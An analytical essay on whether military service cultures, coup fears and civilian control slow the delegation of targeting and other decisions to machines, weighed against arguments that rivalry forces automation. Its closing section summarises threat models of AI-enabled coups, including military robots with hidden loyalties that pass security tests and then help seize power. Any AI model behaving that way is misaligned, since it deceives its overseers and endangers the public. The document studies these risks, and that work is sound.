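# Service cultures, coup-proofing and civilian control as brakes on military automation

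## Who decides on military automation, and what would count as a brake

Military automation means moving tasks in armed forces from people to machines. These tasks range from holding an aircraft level to choosing what to bomb. Most of the controversy concerns delegation, the form of automation in which a machine makes a decision that a person used to make.

Strategists often argue that competitive pressure leaves states little choice about delegation. If one side's weapons pick their targets in a second and the other side's wait for an officer to approve each shot, the slower side may lose. So each side delegates because its rivals do, or because it fears that they will. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons reports that senior Pentagon officials have said the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

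The argument treats a state as a single actor, but armed forces include pilots protecting their careers, lawyers applying rules and commanders who may face an inquiry, and the politicians above them want to keep control of the use of force. Some rulers fear their own generals more than any foreign army. A domestic brake is anything inside a state that delays, narrows or prevents delegation that rivalry would otherwise favour. Whether such brakes are strong enough to matter is a factual question, but it is hard to answer, partly because people use the word "autonomous" for quite different machines.

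### Remote control, autonomy and advice

If a fighter pilot moves from the cockpit to a trailer on the ground and flies the aircraft by radio, the aircraft becomes an uncrewed system, but nobody has delegated the decision to shoot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy specialists know as Directive 3000.09, calls such an aircraft a "remotely operated platform", meaning one that an operator actively controls from somewhere else.

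The aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon system if its radio link is cut and its software searches an area, classifies a certain truck as a missile launcher, and fires. The directive defines such a system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon so long as a person chooses what it hits. A fairly simple machine can meet the definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably does.

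Decision-support software advises a commander by merging sensor feeds, proposing targets or suggesting a plan, and it need not be attached to any weapon. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. Formally, the human still decides. But *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that software which assigns targets and determines when to strike will soon do so with no operator involved, and that the Pentagon should count it as an autonomous weapon in its own right. There is a good case for watching decision-support software closely, because an officer who approves a list of targets without time to check it has in practice delegated the choice.

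A service (an army, navy, air force or similar branch) can resist remote control and accept automated targeting, or the reverse. Remote control takes fighter pilots out of the cockpit, where they earn their standing, but it leaves a human in charge of killing. Targeting software keeps them in the cockpit, so an air force might buy it gladly while fighting remotely flown aircraft for years. An army with no pilots to protect might accept the remote aircraft at once but balk at letting it choose targets, because a commander would have to answer for the result. The number of drones a country owns is therefore a weak indicator of how much it has delegated to machines.

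The same drone could be an autonomous weapon or not, depending on its settings and the orders given to its operator, so its specifications alone don't show how much a force has delegated to it. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can find and track targets by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who watches and can step in. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each target.

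### The American division of labour

In the United States, the services recruit, train and equip forces and hand them to combatant commands, which conduct operations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command of the US military explains. Orders for operations go from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, who have to fight with the forces the services have provided. The services therefore have most of their influence before operations begin, when they shape which machines exist, who learns to run them, and whether running them leads to promotion.

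Each service also contains communities, which are career groups, such as fighter pilots or submariners, with their own promotions and identity. Each also has a service culture, the shared beliefs about what the service is for and which work carries prestige. In *Tinted Blue*, Donnithorne (2010), writing as a serving officer, found that the US Air Force loved technology but still treated the crewed airplane as "first among equals". He also found that its members often felt more loyal to a machine or a trade than to the Air Force itself. That combination explains how a service of technology enthusiasts could be slow to accept a new aircraft.

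Civilian control, the authority of political leaders over the armed forces and the use of force, is supposed to settle such disputes, but it does so imperfectly. Donnithorne borrows a model from the political scientist Peter Feaver, who treats civilians as an employer and the military as an employee who knows far more about the job. The military can "work" (do things the way civilians want) or "shirk" (do them its own way). Its choice depends on how far its preferences differ from the civilians', how much it cares, and how likely civilians are to notice and punish shirking. Donnithorne adds that these preferences come from culture. He tested this on three episodes in the history of one service, so it is better treated as a plausible mechanism than as a law. If he is right, the military should delay automation most where a machine threatens a prestigious role and civilians are not watching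 closely.

Civilian officials hold a veto over many kinds of autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the services develop the weapons and combatant commanders use them, but these kinds need approval from two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a military officer, before development and again before use. Civilian leaders can also press for faster automation. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and ordered the national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to its rapid deployment.

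Congress votes the money and writes the statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the department, the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, other senior civilians, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the lists of officers for promotion. Congress's rules on autonomous weapons are weaker than these general powers and mostly require the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, notify it when an official waives the directive, and report yearly on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029.

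Suppliers also have a say, though the government can take it away. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In June Trump's memorandum required agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or block an AI system that the forces depend on.

One decision in late 2026 involved nearly all these bodies. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the forces. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", so it would take over some of what the services now do. The services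 will still have a role, because each is to set up its own component of the command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command on a tight timetable. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November from the two officials who run the project. They set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics, 31 December for conferring with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander. The command is to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials noted that if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate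 available authorities as necessary". Here the top civilians are pushing for automation, and any brake would have to come from Congress or the services. The services could comply on paper while sending the new command their less promising officers.

### Autocracies, and the limits of American evidence

An autocracy may have similar formal offices but make the real decisions elsewhere. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, and political officers serve alongside commanders. After 1979, Iran's leaders built up the Revolutionary Guard alongside the regular army, with its own ground, naval and air arms. Such a force can fight foreigners and also stop the army from seizing power. Creating one is a typical form of coup-proofing, which means taking measures to make a coup harder. A ruler who fears a coup will ask who inside the country would control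 any new weapon. The answer could lead him to reject a machine, or to favour one that replaces soldiers he does not trust.

How such regimes decide on particular weapons is mostly secret. Nearly all the detailed evidence is American, because the Pentagon publishes rules, Congress asks for reports, and officers write critical studies of their own services. The United States therefore has to serve as the main case, although it is unusual. It is very rich, its services are strong enough to bargain with political leaders, and it has no history of successful coups. A brake that works there may be missing elsewhere, and fear of a coup, possibly the strongest brake in some countries, hardly appears in the American evidence.

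### What a brake can do

Suppose engineers have a working aircraft that can choose its own targets, but the air force does not want it. The mildest effect of the air force's opposition is delay. The aircraft enters service in ten years when it could have done so in three. Another effect is narrowing, where the air force uses the technology only for minor roles, such as flying the aircraft as a decoy while crewed squadrons keep the strike missions. A third possibility is redirection, where the money and effort go to automation that leaves the pilots' role alone, such as targeting software for the cockpit. The strongest effect is prevention, which means the aircraft never enters service.

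Redirection is easy to overlook, and it can leave a force as automated as before, but in a different place. Narrowing can be reversed quickly, because the force already has the aircraft and only the orders have to change. Prevention is the hardest to establish, because for many years it looks the same as delay.

None of these effects shows by itself that domestic forces are stronger than rivalry. A brake outweighs competitive pressure only if a military does not delegate a task to machines even though it is technically possible and its rivals do so. A brake that fails this strict test may still matter a good deal, since a five-year delay might span a whole war. The test also has to specify dates, because if a service holds out for five years after its rivals have moved, the brake has outweighed the pressure only for those five years.

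Automation should be called "technically possible" only with reference to a particular task. The Harpy could attack radars without human help more than thirty years ago, but radars emit signals that reveal their location. A gunman in a crowd emits no such signal, so the Harpy does not show that autonomous attack on any target has been feasible since the 1990s, or that only culture or law has prevented it.

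Whether rivals already field fully autonomous weapons is just as disputed. In February 2025 Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U that, according to Just Security, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. The CSIS analysts write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform and that Russia has come closest. Later in the same paper, they urge the United States to hurry because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements conflict, and the cautious one seems safer while claims about the V2U's abilities rest on such reports.

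Just Security's analysis holds that, on a natural reading of the directive, the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. No report contradicts this, though the Pentagon has never said so outright. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not forbid them either. Even if American forces have fielded none, this would not yet show that domestic brakes had overcome competitive pressure, because it is unclear whether any rival has a reliable weapon of this kind.

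### Ruling out the duller explanations

A military may leave a machine unused because it does not work. Just Security's analysis points out that limits on the use of autonomous weapons often come from technical weaknesses, since the weapons can react unpredictably to their surroundings, be hacked, or hit unintended targets. A commander who rejects a weapon because it confuses tractors with tanks is not doing so to protect his profession.

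Cost is harder to judge. A service that rejects an aircraft because it is too expensive would do so whatever its culture. But the cost estimate usually comes from the service itself, and Feaver's problem of the employee who knows more than the employer applies here. Ministers and outside researchers may both struggle to tell whether the price is the real reason or an excuse.

A force may also hold back from automation because it doesn't need it. Remote control is good enough while the radio link holds, and a force whose recent enemies could not jam its signals had little reason to let weapons select targets without an operator. The war in Ukraine changed that. The CSIS analysts describe the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, since jamming, terrain or distance can break it, and they count three to six people supporting a single small attack drone.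 Restraint under those conditions would be much stronger evidence of domestic brakes than restraint in a war against insurgents was.

A domestic brake on automation need not be resistance. Donnithorne presents two accounts of the Air Force's record with uncrewed aircraft. The historian David MacIsaac held that most pilots take it as an article of faith that a crewed aircraft does any mission better. Thomas Ehrhard, who studied the development of uncrewed aircraft in depth, discounted pilot bias. He blamed the service's feudal structure and the lack of an operational constituency, a group of users inside the Air Force who would fight for the machines. Either would count as a brake, because a brake does not have to be intentional. If Ehrhard is right, new robotics careers and a new command should remove the brake by creating the missing constituency, but if MacIsaac is right, the pilots will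 resist those too.

The strongest evidence of a brake would be a case in which one service dropped a machine that had passed its trials and had funding, while another service or a rival state facing much the same threat bought and used it. Letters or minutes in which the people who dropped it gave their reasons would also help, although officers seldom write down that they are protecting their own jobs.

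## The view that rivalry overrides domestic resistance

Many writers on the risks of AI grant that officers, lawyers and politicians may dislike handing decisions to machines. They doubt that this will matter for long, because a country that lets such people stand in the way will lose to one that doesn't. Their argument has four steps:

1. Machines make some military decisions faster than people do, or do the same work at a lower cost.
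2. A force that keeps a person in every decision will therefore lose to a similar force that does not.
3. Governments can see this coming, so they delegate before a defeat forces them to.
4. People at home who object lose. Leaders overrule or replace them, and if leaders fail to do so, a rival defeats the whole country.

Each step is plausible. If sixty missiles reach a fleet within two minutes, an officer who has to approve every defensive shot has two seconds for each. A computer choosing the shots would be limited only by how fast the launchers can fire. An admiral who insisted on human approval and lost half his ships would probably drop the requirement, and his successor would if he didn't.

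Rivals also need to match each other's speed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause disaster, describes a loop in which AI speeds up the fighting, people struggle to make good decisions in the time left, and militaries come under pressure to hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up the fighting again.

Cost also favours automation. According to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, the Pentagon's candidates for mass production included combat drones at a tenth to a hundredth of the price of the crewed aircraft they could replace. One manufacturer, Kratos, claimed it could build several hundred of its Valkyrie aircraft a year for $2 million to $5 million each. A country that buys that many aircraft will struggle to find a trained operator for each one,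 and an obvious solution is to let the aircraft make more of their own decisions.

### Posen and Britain's air defences

The best-known theory of how a foreign threat overcomes a conservative military long predates today's AI. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen tested two theories against the way France, Britain and Germany prepared for war between 1918 and 1939. According to organisation theory, armed forces behave like any large bureaucracy. They seek independence, money and a predictable routine, so if nobody interferes they keep preparing for the kind of war they already know. According to balance-of-power theory, governments watch their rivals and respond when one becomes dangerous.

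Together these predict when a military will change. In quiet years civilians leave it alone and its ideas stagnate. When the threat rises, civilians look closely at what the military is doing and force it to change, often with help from officers who already disagreed with their own service.

Britain in the 1930s seems to fit this view. The heads of the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed the best protection against German bombers was a bomber force of their own. Group Captain John Alexander's history of British fighter defence, *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, quotes the service's chief, Sir Edward Ellington, objecting in 1934 to any more fighters until the RAF had completed a programme of 52 squadrons, only 17 of them fighters. Neville Chamberlain, then the finance minister, persuaded the Cabinet to overrule the Air Ministry and adopt a plan with 28 fighter squadrons. The RAF received nearly twice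 the money officials had proposed, while the army lost half of its proposed allotment and the navy lost 60 per cent.

In January 1935 a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard began work on air defence, and radar was first demonstrated within a month. In late 1937 a minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, gave fighters priority over heavy bombers. Britain used both radar and fighters to win the Battle of Britain in 1940.

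According to Alexander, Posen holds that civilians imposed a defensive strategy on an RAF that wanted an offensive one, and that almost no useful work had been done on air defence before 1934. Alexander disputes this with good evidence. British officers drew up a detailed plan for defending London in 1922–23, based on their experience of German raids in the First World War. Sir Hugh Trenchard, then head of the RAF and a great believer in bombing, proposed only 13 fighter squadrons out of 52, but his senior officers persuaded him to raise the number to 17. In exercises in 1931, fighters intercepted 83 per cent of the daylight raids on London. Tizard had discussed electrical methods of detection at the RAF's air defence headquarters months before his committee first met. The political scientist Stephen Rosen likewise argues that the RAF's leaders supported air defence from 1923 onwards.

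This weakens Posen's account of stagnation more than his account of intervention. The Cabinet ordered the home defence force of the 1920s because it feared French bombers, and Chamberlain did prevail over Ellington. So ministers who feel threatened and control the budget can override a service chief quickly, at least when other officers have spent a decade making the alternative work.

The case is less informative about delegation, because radar was used to direct fighter pilots, who still did the fighting. They gained squadrons, better aircraft and prestige. A minister who wanted to replace them with machines would have had far less support in Fighter Command.

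British ministers were also responding to more than the German threat. Chamberlain wanted to save money and to avoid sending an army to France. Alexander thinks that a more capable British force there would have made the French defeat of 1940 less likely. The French army, another of Posen's cases, faced the same enemy but kept the defensive doctrine associated with the Maginot Line. Those who think rivalry overrides resistance can point to France's defeat, but it supports only the weaker prediction that countries either adapt or are defeated, and many years can pass before either happens.

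### The argument applied to AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety bases the argument on natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) writes that natural selection works on anything that varies, resembles its earlier versions and spreads at different rates, and he expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. In a story he calls speculative and far from certain, people check the machines carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without a mistake, and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". He allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process.

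Hendrycks's claim implies that a country will fall behind if a general successfully resists automation, but not that the general will lose his job. Elsewhere in the paper, he notes that parts of one government often work against each other. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. He uses the example to warn that AI systems with separate tasks may undermine a common goal, but it is also a reason to doubt that a country competes as a unit.

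Hendrycks also explains why leaders might delegate despite knowing the risk. If they think they are fighting for survival, they may well accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons over a 100 per cent chance of losing the war because they held back while their opponents did not. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he co-wrote, makes the same point with a 99 per cent chance of defeat. It also includes a fictional story in which military leaders insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop". They would prefer a world in which every country automated less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back, so they reluctantly phase the human out over time.

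Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve human interests largely because they need humans to run them. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. If a government harms them or the population they come from too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard domestic resistance as a real check on governments today, but worry that AI will weaken it.

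They give three reasons why states would let this happen. States that rely on humans for defence may fall behind states that give more power to AI. AI systems can do administrative work faster and more consistently than officials, and in the long run perhaps more cheaply. Rulers may also like that AI systems, if they stay under control, don't build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. They argue that people who resist the pressure to automate "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

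This position is stronger than Hendrycks's because it explains how domestic resistance could weaken over time. An air force with ten thousand pilots has ten thousand people with a reason to oppose further automation. Once automation has cut that number to five hundred, the opposition is smaller even if nobody has been persuaded.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and predicts that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators. "Inevitably" is too strong, because officers judge weapons partly by the beliefs of their own community. The paper argues more believably that refusing a superior system may come to look irresponsible. An officer who fears blame might then find it safer to accept the machine.

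### Where the argument is weakest

The trade-off between losing control and losing the war depends heavily on how much a force loses by keeping people in its decisions. Let C be the harm from losing control of the weapons and D the harm from losing the war. Suppose two countries are evenly matched and one has already delegated decisions to machines. If the other delegates too, it runs a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and otherwise has even odds of winning. Its expected harm is 0.1C + 0.45D. If it refuses, and refusal makes defeat 99 per cent likely, its expected harm is 0.99D. Delegating is then the better choice unless losing control is more than 5.4 times as bad as losing the war.

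Suppose instead that refusing to delegate raises the chance of defeat only from 50 to 55 per cent. Delegating then makes sense only if losing control is less bad than losing the war, and few people would think it is if losing control could mean human extinction. These figures are invented, like the ones they replace, but they show that a small military disadvantage would not force anyone to delegate.

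The disadvantage must vary from task to task. Seconds matter when missiles are arriving, but if planners chose a bridge as a target last week, waiting a minute for an officer's approval makes almost no difference. The best-known demonstration of machine speed was a set of simulated dogfights in 2020, in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The figures on cost mostly concern uncrewed aircraft, which a person can still steer from the ground. A critique of the gradual scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has improved very quickly, but that doesn't guarantee a weapon that commanders can rely on in bad weather against an enemy trying to fool it.

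Autonomous weapons may also not do much to change relations between equally matched states, where the fear of falling behind should be greatest. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that if two states can each do the other heavy damage, these weapons will affect crises between them relatively little, because threats are still most credible when they put the threatening state's own people at risk. But this argument is about bargaining, and if fighting broke out, a force could still lose because it was too slow.

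Governments can respond only to threats they perceive, and they often misjudge threats. In 1919 the British government assumed that there would be no great war for ten years, and by 1922 its home defence force had shrunk to 24 aircraft. In the 1930s its estimates of German air strength were often too high. Such mistakes can delay delegation to machines or speed it up. Wars elsewhere help governments notice threats. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that as drones proved decisive in Ukraine, other militaries moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones and AI-assisted command. This is decent evidence that governments plan ahead, but spending more on autonomy falls well short of letting a machine choose targets.

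If governments do not look ahead, the argument relies on defeat in war to eliminate militaries that are slow to automate. Hendrycks himself says that selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. AI systems might go through many generations in a day, but great powers seldom fight each other, so a slow military could go untested for decades.

Leaders also have to be able to overrule their opponents, and Chamberlain had unusual advantages. He controlled the money, and his government could call on scientists who understood the problem and officers who already ran a working system. A minister who depends on one service for both expertise and cost estimates is in a much weaker position. The leader may also be the one who objects. If a president wants to keep a decision for himself, nobody at home can easily overrule him, and only defeat or the fear of it would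 change his mind.

However, delegation may not require a confrontation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. A service could then keep its human-in-the-loop rule, its operators and its ranks while the machine makes the choice. This is probably the most likely way for competitive pressure to override resistance, and it would be hard to detect from outside.

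### What evidence would count against it

Almost no evidence could count against the view that rivalry eventually overrides domestic resistance unless the test has a time limit. Suppose a country's leaders know that a rival has used a reliable autonomous weapon effectively in a war, and they have access to an equivalent weapon and the money to buy it. If they still declined to use it for ten years because of domestic objections, that would be strong evidence against the view. The evidence would be stronger if the leaders had ordered the armed forces to adopt the weapon and the armed forces had successfully resisted. A war in which the side that kept people in its decisions did just as well as the side that delegated them to machines would undermine the premise that delegation gives a military advantage. And if countries with no serious enemies delegated as fast as countries under threat,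 rivalry would not be a good explanation of why either did so.

Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are the nearest thing to a test of this view so far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that several nations have recently given assurances that seem to rule out leaving these decisions to AI, even though a race would leave less time to decide in a crisis. The paper argues that some nuclear powers would probably not keep to such a limit. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and suggests that automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground. The assurances are some evidence that leaders will hold back when automation is dangerous enough. But they were made in peacetime, and a government that thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate might drop them.

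## The views that domestic politics slows automation, and that it speeds it up

Suppose a president orders an air force to replace half its fighter pilots with aircraft that fly themselves. Much of the scholarship on armed forces suggests that the air force will obey slowly and only in part, because fighter pilots run it. Other writers conclude that this power to obstruct speeds automation up, because it gives a leader a reason to replace people in uniform with machines even when no foreign rival is doing so.

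### Careers and identities

Stephen Rosen, who disagrees with Posen about British air defence, thinks a new way of fighting takes hold when it changes who gets promoted. In *Winning the Next War* (1994), he rejects the idea that armies and navies always prepare for the last war. He argues that they can respond to a changed world, but in peacetime must do so in several stages. Respected senior officers first notice that the strategic situation has changed and work out a new theory of how to win. They turn the theory into tasks that units can practise, then create a path to promotion for the officers who practise them.

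Creating that path can take a very long time. A young officer who joins a drone squadron risks her career. If the people who decide on promotions all flew fighters and consider drones unimportant, able officers will avoid the squadron, and twenty years later no general will argue for drones.

Rosen's best-known example is the aircraft carrier. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen’s “New Ways of War”* (2014) retells it from his 1988 essay. The US Navy put Rear Admiral William Moffett, a battleship officer, in charge of its new Bureau of Aeronautics. The aviators objected at first, but Moffett was good at the struggle for power within the officer corps. Rosen thinks the idea of carriers as mobile air bases would have failed if Moffett and his allies had lost that struggle. He counts 24 years from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Pacific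 Fleet issued a manual for fighting with carriers.

If the Pentagon's planned robotics career fields take in their first young officers in 2027, and an officer needs about 25 years to become a general, the first of them will reach that rank in about 2052. But while its young pilots rose through the ranks, the Navy also taught established officers to fly, including the future admiral William Halsey, who qualified at 52. Promotion politics also can't explain all of the 24 years, because the aircraft of 1919 were far too weak to do what those of 1943 did.

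Rosen finds that in peacetime, analysis and the politics of promotion have built new capabilities "slowly but successfully", while in wartime, confusion and urgency have held innovation back. This challenges the expectation that combat forces rapid change. However, most of his evidence comes from the United States between 1905 and 1960, when an army could not change how a weapon behaved overnight by sending it new software, so his wartime finding may not apply to AI.

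An article in Small Wars Journal notes that Rosen traces innovation to competition within a service. His theory implies that a defense secretary who wants innovation should find an officer like Moffett and protect him, whereas Posen's implies that the secretary should issue orders.

Carl Builder, an analyst at RAND, an American research institute, thought politicians could do very little to change the military services. In *The Masks of War* (1989), he argued that each service has a lasting personality, which shapes the problems it sees and the solutions it likes. *Movement and Maneuver* (Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues, 2019), RAND's later study of the same subject, quotes his view that the services are the most powerful institutions in American national security, ahead of the Pentagon, Congress and even the president. He expected reformers to achieve little beyond provoking the services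 into rallying their friends in Congress.

Builder's theory implies that a service will defend the work it identifies with even when giving way would benefit it. The Marine Corps is a good example. In late 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Marines to look for ways to work more closely with US Special Operations Command. The war on terrorism had just begun, and the work might have brought the Marines a great deal of money. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, the Marines spent most of the next four years arguing against a special operations command of their own. Their resistance delayed the command until 2006.

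A service can also interpret a foreign threat to suit itself. In workshops for the RAND study, participants considered how each service would react if the Pentagon focused only on China for ten years. Zimmerman and colleagues concluded that the Army would keep pointing to threats elsewhere, build its budget around them, and neglect unattractive work such as firing missiles at ships from the shore. If they are right, the people who interpret foreign competition for a military have an interest in misreading it. But this was a forecast, and a launcher the Army sent to the Philippines in 2024 can fire missiles that hit ships.

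RAND's update weakens Builder's claim about power. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the combatant commands, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the civilian leadership. Zimmerman and colleagues, who interviewed 70 national security professionals, judge that the services are still the strongest organisations in American defence but that their lead has shrunk. They also found that service personalities change slowly. The Air Force rejected uncrewed aviation for years and then decided it was a boon. Culture is hard to test as an explanation, because an analyst can attribute both the rejection and the later enthusiasm to it. The RAND team admits that nobody can "prove" a culture the way one proves a scientific law.

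### How much a force has to reorganise

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is easier to test, because it compares many countries and specifies what should slow them down. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can make the necessary changes in recruiting, training or operations. An expensive innovation that fits existing units will spread among rich states, while a cheap one that forces a military to reorganise may spread among small or new forces as the great powers struggle with it.

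Horowitz used suicide bombing as one of his cases. The bomb costs little, but a group has to recruit and train people in a new way, and he expected older, more rigid groups to be slower to do so. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, two critics argued that a group's size indicates its flexibility better than its age does. The two measures give opposite predictions for Ukraine's armed forces, which should adapt quickly because they date only from 1991, but slowly because they are among the largest in Europe. They have adopted drones very fast, though a war for survival explains that at least as well as their youth does.

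The theory also implies that states may not have to copy their rivals. In his earlier dissertation, Horowitz writes that a state can instead counter an innovation, form alliances or move towards neutrality. A country facing autonomous drones, for example, could buy jammers, nets and guns. So when a country does not delegate to machines, domestic politics may have stopped it, or it may have found a cheaper way to respond.

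### Predictions for AI that advises, flies and chooses targets

None of these books is about AI, but their arguments imply fairly clearly that software that advises commanders should spread quickly. A headquarters can install a targeting tool like Maven and keep its ranks, units and recruits as they were, so on Horowitz's theory the main obstacle is money. Builder's theory also implies quick adoption, since merging sensor feeds carries little prestige and drew few officers to the military. Rosen's account suggests that a staff of 200 will accept software that helps it work faster but resist being cut to 20, because the cut would destroy the career paths that most of the people who run headquarters came up through.

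AI that flies aircraft should spread slowly in an established air force, though the three theories give different reasons. Builder's theory implies that pilots will accept a robot that escorts a crewed fighter long before they accept one that replaces it. If Rosen is right, resistance should fade once people who command uncrewed aircraft can become generals. On Horowitz's theory, countries that never had a large pilot corps may overtake those that did, because they have less to reorganise.

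AI that chooses targets is the hardest case to predict. An artillery battery might receive a drone that can find and attack a tank by itself. The crew would still transport, prepare and launch it. Nobody would lose a job or a route to promotion, so neither Rosen nor Horowitz gives much reason to expect delay, although the battery would have delegated the decision to kill. A swarm of drones that replaced the whole battery would meet far more resistance, even if a person approved every target. Builder's theory could predict resistance in both cases if officers see deciding when to kill as the essence of command, but one would first have to show that they do.

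The theories therefore give good reasons to expect delay when machines replace people with status, but much weaker reasons to expect delay in delegating decisions to them. If domestic forces do slow the automation of target selection, legal duties and fear of blame are more likely causes than threats to careers.

### Why a ruler might want machines without a foreign rival

People in uniform can refuse orders as well as delay carrying them out. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would have carried out the attack.

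Heather Roff describes what this might mean for dictators in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory of how leaders stay in power, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. In this theory, a leader needs the support of a "winning coalition" drawn from the "selectorate", the larger group of people with some say in who rules. He keeps the coalition's members loyal by giving them money, status or other benefits.

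A dictator's coalition has to include the people who carry out violence for him. Roff points out that such people are corruptible, jealous and fickle, so every oppressive regime so far has rested on a precarious balance. Autonomous weapons don't have to be paid. If a ruler linked them to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity, he could repress the population without a large police force or militia. He could also frighten members of his coalition into supporting him instead of buying their support.

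Suppose a ruler pays 10,000 guards $20,000 a year each, or $200 million in total. If machines let him manage with 500 guards at the same wage, he would save $190 million a year, less the cost of the machines. He would also have 9,500 fewer armed men to fear, which may matter more to him than the money.

By this reasoning, a dictator should want the weapons even without an arms race or a serious foreign enemy, because the demand is domestic. Foreign rivalry may still create the supply. Roff assumes that other militaries will develop the weapons and that these will then spread, so that a regime unable to build them could buy them openly or on the black market.

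Roff answers two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose members expect something in return. She accepts this, but replies that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that didn't depend on people to carry out the violence. The second is that terrorised populations eventually rebel. She thinks whether they do depends on the regime's technology and its access to foreign aid or easy revenue, and that one ruler's success would encourage others to try. Her replies show that the danger is possible but not that it is likely, and in 2016 she had no case of automated repression to examine.

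A reader's comment under the essay describes a more modest version that seems closer to what current machines could do. Robots for riot control might still need many remote operators, but a ruler could put the operators, unarmed, in a few buildings where a small number of armed loyalists watch them, and digital records would show who had disobeyed. The robots could also take more risks than police officers and use less lethal force, so protesters would have fewer martyrs. The ruler would still depend on people, but he would need fewer of them and could watch them more closely.

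### Coups with AI

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought extended the argument to democracies. Its report, *AI-enabled coups*, describes three ways advanced AI could help a very small group, or even one person, take power.

One risk is single loyalty, where a head of government or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. Someone planning a coup normally has to persuade many people to join in or stand aside, but a leader with such systems would not.

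Hidden loyalty differs in that the official owner doesn't know about it. The head of an AI project could build systems that behave normally but secretly serve him. The report gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the armed forces deploy them. A government could unknowingly deploy such systems while automating for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with a rival.

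The last mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup. This can happen even if the armed forces have not automated anything.

A leader has a motive to automate his army if the machines would be loyal only to him. But if he can't tell whether they are secretly loyal to the company that built them, he has good reason to keep his soldiers. *AI-enabled coups* is therefore better evidence that automation would be dangerous than that rulers will hurry towards it. Its scenarios also depend on AI far more capable and dependable than a drone that can recognise a tank.

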